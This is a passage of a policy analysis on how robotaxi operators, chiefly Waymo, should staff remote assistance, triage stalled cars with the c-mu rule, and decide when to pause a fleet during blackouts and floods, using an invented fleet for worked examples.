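A maximum waiting time, like California's 30-second rule for emergency officials' calls, gets closer to what the public needs. Waymo opposes a similar standard for rider support, arguing in its January filing that staffing and response times will vary as fleets grow and cars handle more by themselves. That argument is stronger against a fixed staffing ratio than against a time limit, which takes fewer staff to meet when cars need less help.

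A time limit would have to apply to each hour, though, or to a test in which many cars ask for help at once. The invented fleet sends about seven million requests a year, and its one-hour blackout produces about 1,200, nearly all with long waits. If compliance were measured over the whole year, the company could still report answering more than 99.9% of requests promptly.

The United States has no federal rule of either kind for remote assistance, and Markey's office found no federal standards for it. The bill he was preparing in March would cover where assistants work, their qualifications, the delay on the link and reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). That list does not include a minimum number of staff or a duty to prepare for a surge.

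### Paying for people who rarely work

Missy Cummings goes further and proposes making backup remote operations mandatory. She argues that the main job of remote staff is to help when the cars fail to respond as they should, so a team that collapses in an emergency has failed at that job. Cyprus Mail reported that she and Philip Koopman also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

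A size threshold makes sense because the harm grows with the number of cars. In the hypothetical blackout, a fleet of 50 would need only five assistants, and 50 stalled cars would block far fewer streets than 650. Requiring a second centre would protect Motional and May Mobility, each of which has all its assistants at one site. But it wouldn't be enough, because Waymo's cars still waited for help even though the company already had several centres.

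Keeping 60 more assistants on duty day and night, enough to absorb the surge, would cost the invented company about $21 million a year and raise the cost of remote help from 75 cents per vehicle-hour to $3.75. If severe blackouts totaled nine hours a year, the company would need the extra staff for about 0.1% of the time it paid them for. Paying the 60 people $5 an hour to stay on call would cost $2.6 million a year, plus their wages when called. For about the same money, the company could keep eight more assistants on duty at all times, and they would do as much work in the first hour as on-call staff who arrived after 45 minutes.

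Companies will tend to hire fewer backup staff than the public would want, since much of the harm from a stall falls on bus passengers, fire crews and other drivers. That is the best argument for Cummings's rule. But the same money may do more good if spent on software. In the invented blackout, removing nine in ten dark-signal requests cuts the team required by 47 people, but a rule that fixed the size of the backup team would not let the company employ fewer people. A rule that required answers within a set time during a simulated blackout would let each company choose between software and staff. Companies that chose staff could offset most of their wages by giving them other work on ordinary days that they can drop at once, such as reviewing recordings.

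## Deciding which vehicle to help first

Ten minutes into the hypothetical blackout, 316 of the fleet's 800 cars are stopped, and the 15 assistants release ten cars a minute. Suppose 32 of the stopped cars are blocking junctions. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, clearing all 316 cars takes about 32 minutes, and a car in a junction waits nearly 16 minutes on average. If the same 15 assistants help those 32 first, the last of them gets an assistant after about three minutes, and the other 284 cars wait about a minute and a half longer on average.

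The three-minute estimate holds only if no more cars stop in junctions meanwhile. At this point in the blackout about 32 cars a minute are stopping, and if one in ten blocks a junction, clearing all the junctions takes nearly five minutes. After that the assistants can deal with each new car blocking a junction almost at once, since one of the 15 becomes free every six seconds on average.

First come, first served works well on an ordinary day. The average wait is one second, so no car gains much by jumping the queue, and no car gets overlooked. In a mass stall, though, when a car requested help has little to do with how much harm it is doing. A car that pulled up at an empty kerb at 5:01 PM would get help before one that stopped on tram tracks at 5:02.

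### The c-mu rule

A standard alternative from scheduling theory is the c-mu rule, which serves the request with the highest c × μ first. Here c is the cost of keeping a request waiting for one minute, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the rate at which an assistant finishes requests of that kind. Since μ is one divided by the handling time S, c × μ equals c / S, the waiting cost per minute of work.

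The reason is easiest to see with two neighbouring requests, A and B. If an assistant takes A first, B waits an extra S(A) minutes, which costs c(B) × S(A). If B goes first, A waits an extra S(B) minutes, which costs c(A) × S(B). Nobody else's wait changes. So A should go first when:

c(A) ÷ S(A) > c(B) ÷ S(B)

The best order is from the highest score to the lowest, because any other order can be improved by swapping two neighbouring vehicles in the queue.

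The rule sometimes puts the less harmful car first. Suppose a car in a junction causes 10 points of harm a minute and needs 90 seconds of an assistant's time, while a car at a crash scene causes 15 points a minute and needs ten minutes. Helping the junction car first adds 22.5 points of harm while the crash-scene car waits, compared with 100 points if the order is reversed.

*A Simple Policy for Multiple Queues with Size-Independent Service Times* (2013) calls the rule classical and cites proofs that it is optimal under many assumptions about how jobs arrive. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) states that with a single server, the rule minimises the expected total cost of waiting if each job has a fixed cost per unit of time. With 15 assistants the swapping argument is only approximate, because neighbouring requests may go to different people, but in a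 queue of 300 the error is small.

A backlog after a mass stall looks most like the problem in *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), where a fixed set of jobs is already waiting. Any order that keeps the staff busy finishes the whole set at the same time, so the order affects only how long each job waits. The paper is mainly about a scheduler that has to learn, as it works, the jobs' holding costs, meaning how much harm each job's waiting does. A robotaxi company has too few mass stalls to learn from, so it has to set these values in advance, by judgement.

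### Where the rule goes wrong

Delaying some requests does little harm until a certain moment, and then a great deal. A car on tram tracks does little harm until the next tram arrives. The "generalised" c-mu rule lets the penalty for delay change with time, and ranks each request by the penalty that one more minute would add now. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out that this rule gives a job with a deadline priority only after the job has missed it. In the paper's simulations, serving these jobs before their deadlines cut the total penalty substantially when traffic was normal. If a tram is due in six minutes and the answer takes 90 seconds, an assistant has to start within four and a half minutes, and the ranking should reflect that from the beginning.

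California has just passed a law with a deadline of this kind. Senate Bill 1246, which takes effect in July 2028, will penalize operators whose vehicles block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A company that ranked requests by its own fines would have little reason to hurry in the first 25 minutes, so a triage system should rank them by harm to the public instead.

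A fleet is also a closed group, so a car that gets help will soon need it again. The cμ rule isn't always optimal in such a group, and *When does the cμ rule apply to finite-population queueing systems?* (2005) derives conditions under which it is. In the invented blackout, a car that returns to carrying passengers stops again after about 15 minutes, perhaps in a junction. So if two cars are doing equal harm, the assistant should probably first free the one that is about to park.

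The rule fails worst for cars that remote help can't move at all. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the city's supervisors that this sometimes happens, KQED reported. For such a car μ is zero, so its score is zero however much harm it does, and a dispatcher who followed the rule literally would leave it until last. As soon as an assistant finds that a car won't respond, they have to pass the request to field crews with its rank unchanged.

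### A ranking for dispatchers

Most people couldn't estimate c for every car during an emergency, but they could sort the cars into a few ranks. The table does this for the invented fleet. The costs are also invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

| Rank | Situation | Cost per minute ÷ minutes of work | Data needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the path of an ambulance or fire engine | 100 ÷ 1.5 = 67 | The car's position, and the address and route of the emergency | The company and the city's dispatchers |
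| 2 | On rail tracks | 50 ÷ 1.5 = 33 | A map of the tracks, and when the next train or tram is due | The company and the transit agency |
| 3 | Blocking a junction | 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 | The car's exact position, and whether others can get past | The car's cameras |
| 4 | Rider in distress | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | The help button, the cabin camera and a conversation | Rider support |
| 5 | Parked harmlessly | 0.1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.07 | The car's position at the kerb, and whether anyone is inside | The car |

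Rank 1 should cover cars that obstruct crews on their way to an emergency, block the entrance to a fire station, or intrude on a scene where firefighters are working. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists all three among the fire department's complaints about driverless cars. The department had logged about 50 written reports by August 2023. A car outside a fire station belongs in rank 1 even when no engine is due out, because nobody knows when the next call will come.

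Vehicles stopped on rail tracks come second because a tram can't steer around them, so they risk causing a crash as well as a delay. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) mentions a video of a Waymo stuck on San Diego's trolley tracks.

A distressed rider ranks below a blocked junction because most alarms about riders turn out to be minor. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Remote staff try to wake the rider through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras, then call 911 if they get no response. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. If a true emergency scores 100 points a minute and a nap scores 1, an unresponsive rider scores about 4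 on average. But a rider who reports chest pain goes straight to rank 1, along with any car that blocks the ambulance's way to her.

The same averaging applies to every rank, because the software will sometimes put a car in the wrong one. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the c-mu rule to jobs whose type is predicted, weighting the costs according to how often the predictions are wrong. If 2% of the cars labelled "parked harmlessly" were really blocking a fire station, the average cost of that label would rise from 0.1 to about 2.1. Its score would be 1.4, higher than an unresponsive rider's. A company that can't trust its labels should take a few seconds to check the cars in the bottom rank before leaving them for an hour.

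Riders may also learn that pressing the help button gets a car moving. *The disadvantage of the Cμ-rule when customers are strategic* finds that the rule remains optimal when someone centrally controls who joins the queue, but can lose its advantage otherwise. Having rider support talk briefly with the rider before a car moves up would provide that control. The company could also raise a car's rank after, say, 20 minutes with someone inside, so that riders in parked cars don't wait indefinitely.

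Software has to do most of the sorting. A person who took ten seconds per request would need 53 minutes to rank the 316 cars, and could rank only six of the 32 that stop each minute. The company knows where its cars are, so it can assign ranks 3 and 5 with little outside information. For rank 1 it depends on the city, whose "avoid the area" notices give the locations of emergencies. A small program could match those notices against the positions of stopped cars, and it would work even if the cars never received the notices.

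Waymo certifies its agents by type, so not every assistant can take every request. Saghafian and Veatch (2016), in *A cµ Rule for Two-Tiered Parallel Servers*, study a system in which each server has one kind of job that only it can do and another that all servers can do. Their rule puts the specialist jobs first. For a fleet, this suggests that the few people who can deal with police and fire crews shouldn't be confirming dark traffic signals while those crews wait.

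### Cars that block other cars

The ranking so far treats each car separately. It can fail badly in the kind of jam Smith described, where robotaxis block one another and particular cars have to be freed first.

Suppose six robotaxis are stopped in a line on one street in the hypothetical blackout. The first is waiting for a confirmation at a dark signal, and the sixth has stopped across the junction behind. A system that ranks each car separately puts the sixth at the top, because it is blocking the junction, and the first near the bottom. An assistant answers the sixth car, which can't move because five cars are in front of it, and the 90 seconds are wasted. Careless triage can therefore be worse than first come, first served, which would have done better here because the car at the head of a line has usually stopped first.

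Scoring the jam as a whole fixes this. Suppose delaying the sixth car adds 10 points a minute and delaying each of the other five adds 1, for a total of 15. If the five cars behind are only waiting for the road to clear, one 90-second answer to the first car frees all six. The jam then scores 15 ÷ 1.5, or 10, and goes ahead of a lone car in a junction. If each of the six needs its own answer, the jam takes nine minutes of work and scores about 1.7, so the lone car goes first. The dispatcher therefore needs to know which cars are stuck only because of the car in front, and the company can work out much of this from the cars' positions and requests.

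It would also help to give the whole jam to one assistant, who could see all six cars in order and release them from the front. Otherwise six assistants each open one request and see only the car ahead. Smith says that robotaxi companies have inadequate systems for "assessing, triaging, queuing, assigning, and reassigning" requests when too many come in. Reassignment matters here because a car's place in the order changes whenever another car moves.

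Some jams have no front vehicle to help first. If four robotaxis surround a block and each waits for the next, no single answer will release them. One car has to reverse or squeeze aside, and if its software won't allow that, someone has to go there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a small case of this kind, involving three Waymos on a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it sensed them.

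### The emergency line as a second queue

Calls from police officers, firefighters and 911 dispatchers form a separate queue, and they are often the only way to learn which vehicles belong in rank 1. If callers wait behind hundreds of cars, the company won't find out which of those cars is blocking an ambulance.

That seems to be what happened on 20 December 2025. According to SFMTA, the dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line between about 3 and 8 PM, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 centre was meanwhile handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, so the dispatchers on hold were needed elsewhere.

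At 5:14 PM the city sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the line at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 PM, firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue in Chinatown, and the city sent driverless companies an "avoid the area" notice. It sent another at 5:37. The first crew got through, but a Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue and delayed another unit. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Waymo had received the address of the fire 11 minutes before the dispatcher called, so a ranking that used the notices could have moved that car to the top without a call.

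Mayor Daniel Lurie's text at 5:46 was about the same fire. It was one of five he sent Waymo's co-chief executive in three hours, naming blocked places across the city, according to Mass Transit. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said he reached an executive "pretty immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. In effect, urgent requests got priority by going through one person, the mayor. This had also happened on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

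When the state's regulator asked in January, Waymo said its cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances," according to Axios. The city's fire dispatch records contain only three, the third being the car at the burning substation. But Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved themselves, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which they had done so and believes crews left others unrecorded.

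The line would have needed few people. The 31 calls averaged five minutes each, including time on hold. Even if handling them took that long, they would have kept one person busy for only half of the five hours. By Erlang's formula, three dedicated people would have answered about 98% of the calls immediately. If all 31 had come within one hour, six people would have answered about 95% immediately. The true need is somewhat higher, because police and fire crews in the street also call, and so do other cities. But some of the 31 calls were repeats that a prompt answer would have prevented.

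Those few people have to be kept off every other queue, or the company will reassign them just when they are needed. They also need the authority to move a car to the top of the assistants' list and to send a road crew. California now requires a person to answer within 30 seconds, but a quick answer does little for an ambulance crew if that person can only put the request in another queue.

### What Waymo has changed

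At the March hearing, Waymo told the supervisors that it had increased training for the people who answer its emergency line and was creating a "triage-type" system for ranking operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. These changes, and the open line for large events that Sam Cooper described, address failures from that evening. The accounts of the hearing don't describe the ranks, the data used to set them or how the system treats cars that block one another. It's also unclear whether the emergency line now has its own staff.

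The best measure of whether triage works would be how long stalled cars obstruct traffic, but Waymo wouldn't give the supervisors that figure. If cars in junctions wait as long for help as cars at the kerb, the company is still answering in order of arrival. Outsiders can't make that comparison, and the Fourth of July gridlock four months after the hearing gave them little reason for confidence. Lurie wrote afterwards of reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A firefighter who can't move a car by hand has to phone the company, and the wait for help then depends on the call's place in the queue.

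## Pausing the whole fleet

Triage determines which cars wait longest, but it doesn't stop more cars from joining the queue. In the invented blackout, a car that gets an answer goes back to carrying riders and stops again about 15 minutes later. A fleet-wide pause prevents these repeat stops. The operator orders all the vehicles in an area to stop taking trips and park or return to the depot.

### The steps of a pause

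1. Refuse new trips. The company can do this for a whole city in seconds, without any work from the assistants.
2. Finish the trips under way or end them early. Finishing is kinder to riders but keeps cars on the road for longer.
3. Get the empty cars out of junctions and off rail tracks.
4. Park at the nearest suitable kerb and stay there.
5. Return to the depots in waves, once the streets can take the traffic.

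Waymo says that on 20 December 2025 it first told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

A company that ordered every car to stop at once would cause a mass stall. Ten minutes into the hypothetical blackout, 484 of the 800 cars are still moving. Stopping them where they are would leave the whole fleet stationary, much of it in traffic lanes. Checking and releasing all 800 cars would take 80 minutes, the same as after a lost connection that stopped every car. An immediate stop makes sense only when driving on is more dangerous than blocking the road, for example after an update that makes the software misread red lights.

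Even an orderly pause creates work for the remote assistants. A car may have to cross a dark junction to reach a free kerb, or other traffic may box it in. During the San Francisco flood of 18 November 2026, a Waymo carrying Amy Gutiérrez stopped at the flooded corner of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. Remote staff took half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane while other drivers honked, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026).

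### What a late pause costs

Suppose first that cars need no more help once they have parked. In the hypothetical blackout, every car still moving parks by itself, and every waiting car parks after one 90-second answer from an assistant. The assistants then only have to clear the cars that were already waiting, at ten a minute.

| Pause ordered after | Cars standing at that moment | Time to clear them | Total time cars spend standing |
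|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 184 | 18 minutes | 36 car-hours |
| 10 minutes | 316 | 32 minutes | 113 car-hours |
| 30 minutes | 562 | 56 minutes | 448 car-hours |
| 55 minutes | 633 | 63 minutes | 772 car-hours |

Between the fifth and tenth minutes, each minute of delay adds about 26 cars to the queue and more than two and a half minutes to the time needed to clear it. After half an hour, most of the fleet has stopped, so further delay adds few cars, but the stopped cars stay in the street longer.

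Pausing the fleet early reduces standing time more than adding staff does. In the same hypothetical blackout, cars would stand for a total of 94 car-hours in the first hour even if 60 additional assistants started after five minutes. Pausing the fleet at five minutes instead would cut that to 36 car-hours with no additional staff, though the fleet would also stop carrying people.

Assuming that parked cars need no help underestimates the time needed to clear the queue, because the cars have to drive somewhere to park. Each car in the invented blackout sends one request for every 15 minutes of driving. If all 800 needed another five minutes to reach a kerb, they would send about 267 more requests. With a pause ordered after ten minutes, the queue would then take about 58 minutes to clear instead of 32. If they all set off for a depot 20 minutes away, they would send over 1,000 more requests,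 and the assistants would be busy for well over two hours.

The main reason to park first and return later is that the same trip to the depot would take an eighth as much of the assistants' time once the power is back. But kerb space will probably run out, so some cars will have to go back early. The company can limit how many set off each minute to what its assistants can handle.

### What should trigger a pause

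The number of help requests is the quickest internal signal. The invented fleet normally sends about 67 in five minutes, and its team can answer 100 if each request takes the usual 45 seconds. A running five-minute count would pass 100 about a minute into the blackout. But on a wet Friday evening, with requests 30% above average, about one count in 14 would pass 100 by chance. A company that paused its service each time would soon raise the limit or ignore it.

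The share of the fleet standing still gives fewer false alarms. About ten of the invented fleet's cars are normally stopped for help, and even on that Friday evening the number would almost never reach 80, a tenth of the fleet. In the blackout, it reaches 80 in about two minutes. Waiting the extra minute for a much more reliable signal seems worthwhile, at least when the trouble hits the whole fleet at once. A blackout that spread district by district would take longer to reach either limit.

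Both signals miss cars that have lost contact, so the company should count those cars as stopped and rely on their on-board rules for when to pull over. William Riggs, the engineering professor who defended Waymo, argued in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* that its cars could have pulled over without mobile service on the night of the blackout. He blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

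Waymo's new alert goes off when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly. These requests are rare on an ordinary day, so a small rise is good evidence of a power cut, and a busy Friday shouldn't set off the alert. But it won't detect a flood or a crowd. It may also become less reliable as the software improves, because cars that rarely ask about dead signals could still get stuck in the traffic jams around them. In its January 2026 filing, Waymo says the alert will let the company "begin implementing mitigations more quickly", but doesn't give the threshold or say whether a pause is one of the mitigations.

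An outside warning can prompt a pause before any car is in trouble. On 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Official warnings are public and hard to dispute, but they can come too late. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May 2026, and a Waymo got stuck. The company said it had protections against flooding but the storm had developed too fast, according to CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo paused service in six southern cities after that storm and others, and that the company said it may do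 so whenever flash flooding is possible.

A city can also ask for a pause. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had asked Waymo to take its cars off San Francisco's streets during the blackout, KTVU reported. His first known text to the company that evening came nine minutes before Waymo suspended service, but it isn't clear that the text prompted the suspension.

### Was 5:55 PM too late?

Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged. Philip Koopman's advice in Fortune to stop at the first sign of trouble is too strict as a general rule, because a large fleet has a car stuck somewhere on most days. Taken literally, it would have meant stopping at about 2:20 PM, when firefighters met the Waymo at the burning substation. The surge at 5 PM was different because it showed that the remote team was falling behind.

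At the March hearing, Waymo gave two explanations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. One was its protocol of letting riders finish their trips. The other was that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Concern for riders is a good reason to let trips finish, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones. People whose bookings were refused could have looked for another ride from home or the pavement, while each new trip sent another car, with a person inside, into an area where the traffic lights were out.

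PG&E's restoration estimates are a better excuse for not pausing. If the lights had been about to come back, a suspension would have inconvenienced thousands of people for little benefit. But the queue for remote help can outlast the blackout. In the invented fleet, a one-hour blackout disrupts the service for about two hours and 40 minutes, so even a correct forecast of one more hour would have been a reason to pause. PG&E could not have known how long Waymo's queue was.

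A pause also takes a long time to work. Waymo didn't report that every car was parked or returning until 8:24 PM, almost two and a half hours after the suspension. An order given at 5:05 might not have cleared Grant Avenue before firefighters left for Chinatown at 5:32, and would probably have come too late for the ambulance sent at 5:14. An order at 3 PM would have had a much better chance of helping both. By then Waymo's own buildings had lost power and its cars had been encountering dark traffic signals for about three hours.

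Koopman is right that the suspension came late, by perhaps 45 minutes judging from the queue alone. A cautious operator would have stopped taking bookings in the districts without power at about 3 PM, although that is easier to see afterwards. Waymo's new alert would help with only part of the delay, because the company says it spent some of that time hoping the power would return. Waymo also needs a rule, agreed in advance, about what staff must do when the alert goes off.

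### Two storms in November 2026

Waymo prepared for the storm of 18 November by watching the weather for hours, cutting the number of cars on the road and staying in touch with emergency officials, a spokesperson said. Some cars still got stuck. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that one stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20 AM in front of water spouting from manhole covers, blocking one of the few lanes that other cars could use. Another broke down on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard.

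At about the same time, a rider named Edward Frazer posted that his trip from North Beach to Mission Bay had already lasted an hour and a half, that his car had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach support. If his account is right, the trouble began before 9 AM. The pause appeared in the app at around 11 AM, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

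Lurie counted at least five Waymos stuck in flooded streets, Infobae reported, far fewer than in the blackout. The smaller fleet may have helped, but a flood blocks particular streets while a blackout affects every junction in a district, so comparing the two totals isn't a fair test of Waymo's preparations. Some empty cars drove to charging stations during the night, the last step of a well-timed pause, and service resumed the next morning.

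Five days later, Waymo shut down its Bay Area service before the trouble started. The pause began at 4 AM on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The company cited storm forecasts, exceptionally high "king tides" and public safety advisories, WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Few people are travelling at that hour, so the company can complete every step of a pause before traffic builds.

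The weather was milder than the first warnings. By Wednesday the sun was out and travel was mostly smooth, according to KTVU's *Smooth Thanksgiving travel in Bay Area, despite previous weather hype*. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody knows how many Waymos would otherwise have driven into the water. On Tuesday San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years, and the tides flooded parts of the city, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026).

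The start time is more doubtful. Lurie advised people to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, the day Waymo's service stopped. Forecasters expected the most persistent rain on Tuesday night and the highest tides on Tuesday and Wednesday, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. Some tidal flooding was possible on Monday, but Waymo could probably have kept cars away from the waterfront and served the rest of the city for one more day.

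### Closing part of the map

San Francisco tried a smaller pause for Fleet Week, its naval festival, in October 2026. From Friday to Sunday, between 10 AM and 6 PM, the city's transport agency barred robotaxis from the northern waterfront. They could not serve the Presidio at all. Taxis, Uber and Lyft could still go everywhere, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The agency said it wanted to avoid congestion and protect pedestrians. It had good reason to expect both problems after crowds trapped Waymos near the Fourth of July fireworks.

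An exclusion zone avoids the hard part of a pause, which is getting the cars out, because they never go in. Riders can see the boundary before they book and plan to walk the rest of the way. However, the zone moves drop-offs to its edge, where a line of robotaxis could cause a new jam, so the boundary needs to be on streets where cars have room to stop. Exclusion zones also don't work for unexpected events, because the city has to know the place and hours beforehand.

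### Weighing a false alarm

If the invented fleet's cars were as busy as Waymo's were in February 2026, a needless one-hour pause would lose about 635 rides in an average hour. A pause during a real blackout loses fewer, because most of the fleet is already standing still.

Suppose nine alarms in ten are false and each false one stops the service for an hour. The company would lose about 5,700 rides for each real blackout it caught. Pausing after five minutes instead of 30 would avoid about 410 car-hours of standing, so the company would lose roughly 14 rides for each car-hour avoided. That looks worthwhile if the cars would have stood in busy lanes, because one car in a junction for an hour can delay far more than 14 journeys, but not if most of them could have waited at the kerb. A company can reduce this loss by refusing new trips at the first alarm and ordering cars off the road only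 if the queue keeps growing.

Long pauses are harder to defend. Waymo stopped its Atlanta service for a week in May, although only one car had needed recovery and "a handful" had been held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). The company's concern went beyond one storm, since it had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that month because they might drive into standing water.

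Some rides also matter more than others. A trip ended early can leave someone on a dark or flooded street, and people may need transport most during an emergency. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended studying how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. Today San Franciscans can call a human driver when Waymo stops service. If robotaxis put most of those drivers out of work, a pause during a wildfire could strand people without cars.

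### Who should order a pause?

The company can see how many of its cars are waiting for help and can act within a minute. But it loses fares if it pauses the fleet, and if it doesn't, much of the harm falls on bus passengers and ambulance patients. City officials know where the fires are and bear the consequences, but they can't see how many cars are waiting and have little authority. "Unfortunately, the city cannot regulate Waymo," Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at the March hearing. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field.

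The state has the power to restrict a driverless fleet and has used it. On 17 November 2026, the day before the flood, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, but only after a series of incidents in construction zones and around police vehicles. Waiting for a series of incidents is too slow for a blackout. After the Fourth of July, Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary for standards on driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

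A mayor with unlimited power to pause a fleet may use it because the fleet is unpopular, or keep the cars off the road long after the danger has passed. Goodall's lockdown scenario is an extreme version of this risk. State law already gives emergency officials a much narrower power to keep driverless cars away from a particular scene.

A reasonable rule would let a city's emergency managers order a company to stop accepting new trips and clear its cars from named streets for a few hours at a time, and would let the state extend or cancel the order. The company would choose how and where each car parks, since it knows what its cars can do. It would also have to pause without waiting for an order once a set share of its fleet was standing still. The November talks between Lurie and Waymo led to a pause without such a law, but the two sides had several days' notice of the weather, which they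 wouldn't have in a blackout.

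## Clearing vehicles that remote staff cannot move

A pause gets a fleet off the road only if the cars can still drive. Some can't, because the battery is flat, a door is open, the link is down or the software rejects every path an assistant proposes. Somebody has to go to each of these cars, whether one of the company's own crews, a tow-truck driver, a gig worker, or a nearby police officer or firefighter.

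These cars often wait in two queues, first for a remote assistant and then for a crew. The company may not learn that a car needs a visit until an assistant opens its request and fails to move it, which takes about 64 minutes on average in the invented blackout. Some faults, such as a flat battery or an open door, show up in the car's own data, so the company could send a crew to those cars without waiting for an assistant.

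### One retrieval

Waymo tells riders on a help page that if their car can't continue, a specialist will reach them "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. That is plausible on a quiet day with a crew nearby, but every part of the job takes longer in a mass stall.

Tow operators told the Washington Post that Waymo doesn't give them the car's exact location, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. One said operators could spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a single vehicle. The company normally knows where its cars are, and it is unclear why it would withhold the location.

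San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker or microphone, according to SFMTA. If remote staff can't move the car, they release it for the firefighters to drive. But police assistant chief Nicole Jones told federal regulators that her officers had to put their heads inside the cars to talk to remote staff, and that her department wanted exterior microphones, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a WIRED report from April 2026. The equipment may differ between cars, or it may work badly in a noisy street. In Austin, officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts support, according to public records that the magazine Fast Company obtained in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix, as summarised by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site.

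Someone then has to switch off the automated driving. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer took nearly a minute to do this and drive the car into a nearby garage with Waymo's help. A responder who is on hold can't get that help, and the manual overrides reportedly failed on the Fourth of July.

If the car has power, someone can then drive it to a kerb in a few minutes. A car without power needs a tow. Waymo's cars are electric with all-wheel drive, so they have to travel on a flatbed truck. A flatbed needs clear space beside the car to tilt its bed and winch the car aboard, and there is no such space in a nose-to-tail jam.

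An open door is much simpler to fix. Waymo's cars won't drive with a door open, and remote assistants can't close it. Tow operators can earn more than $20 for closing one through an app called Honk, and the cars also play a message asking passers-by to do it. Waymo uses DoorDash delivery workers for this too, according to Blasting News, an Italian site relaying a TechCrunch investigation. Open doors could become more common in a mass stall, when riders give up and walk. A delivery worker on a bicycle could also reach cars that a truck can't.

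### How many cars did crews retrieve on 20 December?

The published counts for San Francisco's blackout differ slightly.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's filing, January 2026 | Under 4% of 1,593 stoppage events, so 63 at most | Manual retrievals in the affected area between noon and 11 PM |
| SFMTA, February | As many as 64 | The same 4%, rounded up |
| San Francisco County Transportation Authority, March | At least 63 | Manual retrievals, with at least two by first responders |
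| Waymo's spokesperson to KQED, March | 62, and 2 more instances | Retrievals by Waymo's crews or tow trucks, and cars that first responders moved |

The Transportation Authority's "at least 63" presents a maximum as a minimum. The spokesperson's exact numbers are better, but they add up to 64, or 4.02% of the 1,593 stops. That would mean the car drove on by itself in 95.98% of stops, slightly less than the "over 96%" Waymo reported to the state. The two groups may overlap, since a Waymo crew might still have had to fetch a car from the kerb after a firefighter moved it out of the way. It is also possible that one of the cars moved by responders was never counted as a stoppage event.

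Waymo says its total includes cars parked out of the flow of traffic, but it doesn't say how many. There could have been quite a few, because Waymo had told its cars to pull over and park. SFMTA assumed that all 64 cars had stood for a long time, like the cars in the news reports. Some may have, but a parked car can stand for hours without delaying anyone. The retrieval count is therefore a fairly good measure of the crews' workload but a poor measure of the harm to traffic.

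Waymo's count of two cars moved by first responders may also be compatible with the city's count of at least four incidents. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that police had helped at four or more intersections, sometimes by calling the company or a tow truck, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. If these are the same incidents, officers may have driven only two of the cars themselves.

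### The Fourth of July jam

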